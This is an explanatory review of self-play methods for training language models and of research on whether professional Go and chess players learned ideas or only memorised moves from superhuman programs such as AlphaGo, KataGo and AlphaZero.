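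Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to reward the useful habits directly in *STRATAGEM*. They used the same three games but had GPT-4 rate each player's reasoning. The new advantage was

$$A = A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

where φ is higher for general principles than for remarks about particular cards, and ψ is higher if the reasoning develops from turn to turn. A win achieved through game-specific tricks therefore counts for little. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 and from 3.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. With 30 problems in each competition, that is three more correct answers on each.

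When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL, it scored 45% on another competition, AMC 2023, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported an improvement from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test. The benefit of playing games seems to depend heavily on the details of training and testing. Human judges rated STRATAGEM's reasoning in games as more abstract and better developed than the other models' reasoning, but GPT-4's scores had rewarded those same qualities.

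In these three projects, self-play changes a model's weights. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) instead has a language model write each strategy as a computer program. In Car Tag, one of the games it uses, a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The language model receives the current programs for both sides and their scores against each other, and writes a new program for one side, then for the other. The most successful version of the method keeps a collection of strategies. A new program joins the collection if it differs enough from the existing ones. Otherwise, it replaces the most similar program only if it performs better.

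Ordinary self-play rarely finds a plan whose first steps make things worse, but a language model can skip those steps. It can rewrite a few lines of code to turn a strategy of running in a circle into one of following a wave. In Car Tag, its best programs beat strong ones designed by people. Its programs used tree search, reinforcement learning and simple rules of thumb. The language model could have learned all of these from human writing, but it had to play the game to find out which ones worked.

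## What human players learned from the machines

People can learn from a program's better strategy by memorising its moves or by learning an idea that also helps them in positions they haven't seen the program play. Programs changed how people play backgammon and poker, but the best evidence on which kind of learning took place comes from Go, because records of professional games go back to long before AlphaGo and researchers can use KataGo to evaluate every move in them.

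### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, nearly 5.9 million moves in all. In each position they had KataGo choose a move, and they scored the human's move against it:

$$\text{decision quality} = 100 - (W_{\text{KataGo}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

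Each W is KataGo's estimate, in per cent, of the player's chance of winning after the move. If KataGo gives its own move 55% and the human's move 52%, the human's move scores 97.

The scores of human players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose. A typical move scored about 0.6 points higher after superhuman programs arrived, adjusting for differences between players and between stages of the game.

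Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from the historical record. If a game's first nine moves match some earlier game but its first ten match none, the tenth is its novel move, and its novelty is 60 − 10 = 50. Novel moves had tended to come later over the years, because the record of used sequences keeps growing, but after AlphaGo they started to come earlier.

Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. The figures support this only weakly, because each game has just one novel move among its first 60, so the extra improvement in novel moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Exploration may still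 have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

### Did professionals only memorise openings?

Professionals appear to have done more than memorise KataGo's favourite moves, because the about 60% of their moves that differed from those favourites improved too. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent left KataGo's preferred line. Their play improved in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had departed from the record by move 21.

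Players could also have learned novel moves by studying privately with a program. To test this, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated them just before AlphaGo's win, and identified the novel moves again, but the trend hardly changed.

In September 2025 the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argued in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that all these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how memory works in Go. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, but Go players memorise joseki, which cover one corner, and early in the game the corners hardly affect one another. In one of the blogger's own games, the whole-board position was new by move 7, yet up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for the part of the board where they were playing.

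Arithmetic supports the objection. A player who knows 20 sequences for each of the four corners can combine them into 20⁴ = 160,000 boards, more than the number of games in the database, even before counting different orders of play. A player can therefore reach a board that has never been played before using only memorized corner sequences. The test with added games has the same weakness. At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves make only 10,000 openings, a small share of what players could assemble from the programs' corner sequences.

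A move that differs from KataGo's first choice isn't necessarily the player's own idea either. tuesdaybornwhale points out that an early position often has more than ten moves of almost equal value, and that players know many of the program's other choices too.

These arguments show that memory could explain the improvement, but not that it does. Even tuesdaybornwhale counts between five and ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game, such as which joseki suits the rest of the board. An average over all 60 moves cannot separate those decisions from memorized moves.

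The improvement over the first 60 moves looks small when converted into territory. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of those 60 moves, and a gain of 0.6 percentage points on each adds up to 18, or little more than one point of territory. According to tuesdaybornwhale, most games between professionals are decided later.

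### The middle game

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports, from 1.3 million professional moves, that players improved in moves 1 to 50 but not visibly in moves 51 to 140. This is roughly the pattern to expect if players had only memorised openings. Shin and colleagues analysed only the first 60 moves because earlier work had found learning concentrated there.

Professionals improved after open-source programs let them see which lines a program considered and how it evaluated them, not after they saw AlphaGo's games. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players in the army, who had no access to these programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The programs therefore very probably caused the improvement, though the comparison cannot show whether players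 learned moves or ideas.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and also found the strongest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. They estimated a larger gain. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary, move quality rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

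A lack of gains after move 50 is consistent with memorisation, but understanding could produce the same pattern. Openings resemble one another, so a general lesson about them applies in nearly every game, while the fights that follow vary much more. The evidence on moves 51 to 140 also ends by 2020, only about three years after professionals first had strong programs.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another during the first 200 moves of professional games played up to 2026. Their program places a stone on a random empty point, records how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes, and repeats this many times. Two areas get a strong link if their forecasts tend to change together, whether in the same direction or in opposite directions. *Tension*,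 the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, is high when one move can affect many groups and areas at once.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. It is now close to the tension in Leela Zero's games. Better play in general would not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as rank increases.

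This rise in tension is the best sign that the change in human play extends beyond the opening. But tension measures how entangled a game is, and players can still make many mistakes in an entangled game. In balanced positions, human error rates still climbed through the late middle game. Memorised openings that leave more groups unsettled could also raise tension for many moves afterwards. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were much weaker than professionals, so copying strong programs cannot be its only cause.

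### Copying is older than AlphaGo

Professionals have long abandoned moves because a stronger player criticised them. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the best players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. The move had a respectable win rate, but professionals soon stopped playing it. Beheim (2025) describes this case in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of 118,348 games between people since 1600.

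Professional Go players now treat programs as authorities. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero. They suggest that people copy the programs' solutions and then keep using them.

Beheim found that the programs had a surprisingly small effect on how games begin. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas Japanese professionals had created several in the early twentieth century. This is compatible with large changes in joseki, because a corner sequence can change completely while the first two moves stay the same. People had therefore already found the main openings themselves, much as AlphaGo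 Zero later did without human games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

None of these studies can directly distinguish remembering a move from understanding the idea behind it. Testing players on positions they have never seen comes closer. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran such a test using concepts they had extracted from AlphaZero's chess network, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

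They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights **v**, most of them zero, for which

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}\qquad\text{at every step } t$$

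where **z**⁺ holds the network's activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ those along a rejected one. Such a **v** is a candidate concept, something that the preferred plan brings about more than the alternatives do. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

Most candidates were useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Requiring a student with such low agreement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each **v** from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave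 the closer match. This removed 27.1% of those left, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

One surviving concept led to a puzzle in which a grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, let a black pawn advance to h6 and drive it away, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king's position by drawing the pawn forward. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

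Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
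| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, since the variation between concepts implies at least 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, luck alone would seldom produce such a gain.

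Besides luck, practice could explain some of the gain, because the experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles. Some could also come from learning to expect a strange answer. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. The grandmaster with the lowest first score gained the most, and the one with the highest first score gained the least, which often happens when scores depend partly on chance. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

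The final puzzles were new to the grandmasters, so if their gains are real, they did more than copy moves. But the lessons are hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, as using tactical threats to improve where one's pieces stand, and acknowledge that it is not obvious what its examples have in common. They did not test whether the grandmasters later used any of the concepts in their own games.

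### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He started each with two black stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points. He had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He resigned the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The second game opened with a corner sequence of more than 50 moves that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that KataGo invaded the corner and Shin Jin-seo then chose the complicated version over a simpler one, while Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with the choice. Shin played the sequence without error, and after about five minutes a quarter of the board was settled. The memorised moves suited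 Shin, who had a large lead, because settling so much of the board left KataGo less room to create complications.

He could not have memorised the moves that followed. He had said before the match that he would avoid fighting, but his 102nd move cut KataGo's large central group in two. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the cut secured his advantage. It also led to a long fight in which his estimated chance of winning dipped to 89%.

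Shin Jin-seo was cautious about the result. The Korea Times quoted him as saying of games with a two-stone handicap, "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo." He also declined to compare the result with Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo, which came without a handicap. His caution was justified, because a player who wins only 30% of games against KataGo at this handicap would still win about one best-of-three match in five.

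The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, said that without ten years of learning from programs, a human would have struggled even with three stones. That is plausible, but the match cannot confirm it, because it included no equally talented player who had trained without programs. Shin Jin-seo had also spent months studying KataGo and observed that it takes no desperate risks when it is behind, which helps any opponent who starts with a lead.

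### Was move 37 creative?

Schut and colleagues call move 37 a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked. David Silver goes further and calls the move creative. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, he says self-play is itself creative because it is a long series of "micro discoveries". Each one builds on those before it, and after millions of them the program has ideas that nobody taught it.

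The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploratory creativity, which finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, from transformational creativity, which changes some of the rules so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

Move 37 was exploration within the rules of Go, which had allowed a stone on that point for thousands of years. But it lay outside the much smaller space that professionals explored, which was bounded by conventions such as the one against shoulder hits on the fifth line. Even so, saying that AlphaGo changed the convention is a stretch. The closest thing the program had to that convention was the low prior probability its imitation policy gave the move. The search outweighed this prior in one position and left the imitation policy unchanged.

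AlphaGo needed its search to find move 37, but earlier Go programs also searched heavily and played far worse. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% with no search, so a network trained by self-play can propose it from the pattern of stones alone. Explaining how a move was found also does not by itself make it uncreative, though sceptics object that a program able to examine enormous numbers of lines needs no creativity to find a good one. Lee Sedol also read out many variations before he played move 78.

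KataGo rates other moves in the position about as good as move 37, which weakens the more extravagant praise. A move can be creative without being the only good one, but it is hard to argue that AlphaGo found the single brilliant move on the board.

The case for a transformation is stronger if it concerns the conventions human players follow. Silver says that Go players now regard the idea behind move 37 as reasonable, and that AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences have become the norm in top competitions. Beheim agrees that programs have changed many well-known sequences, but finds no new families of openings. Neither gives figures for fifth-line shoulder hits like move 37. Counting them in professional games before and after 2016, in positions where KataGo rates them as good moves, would show whether players have adopted the idea.
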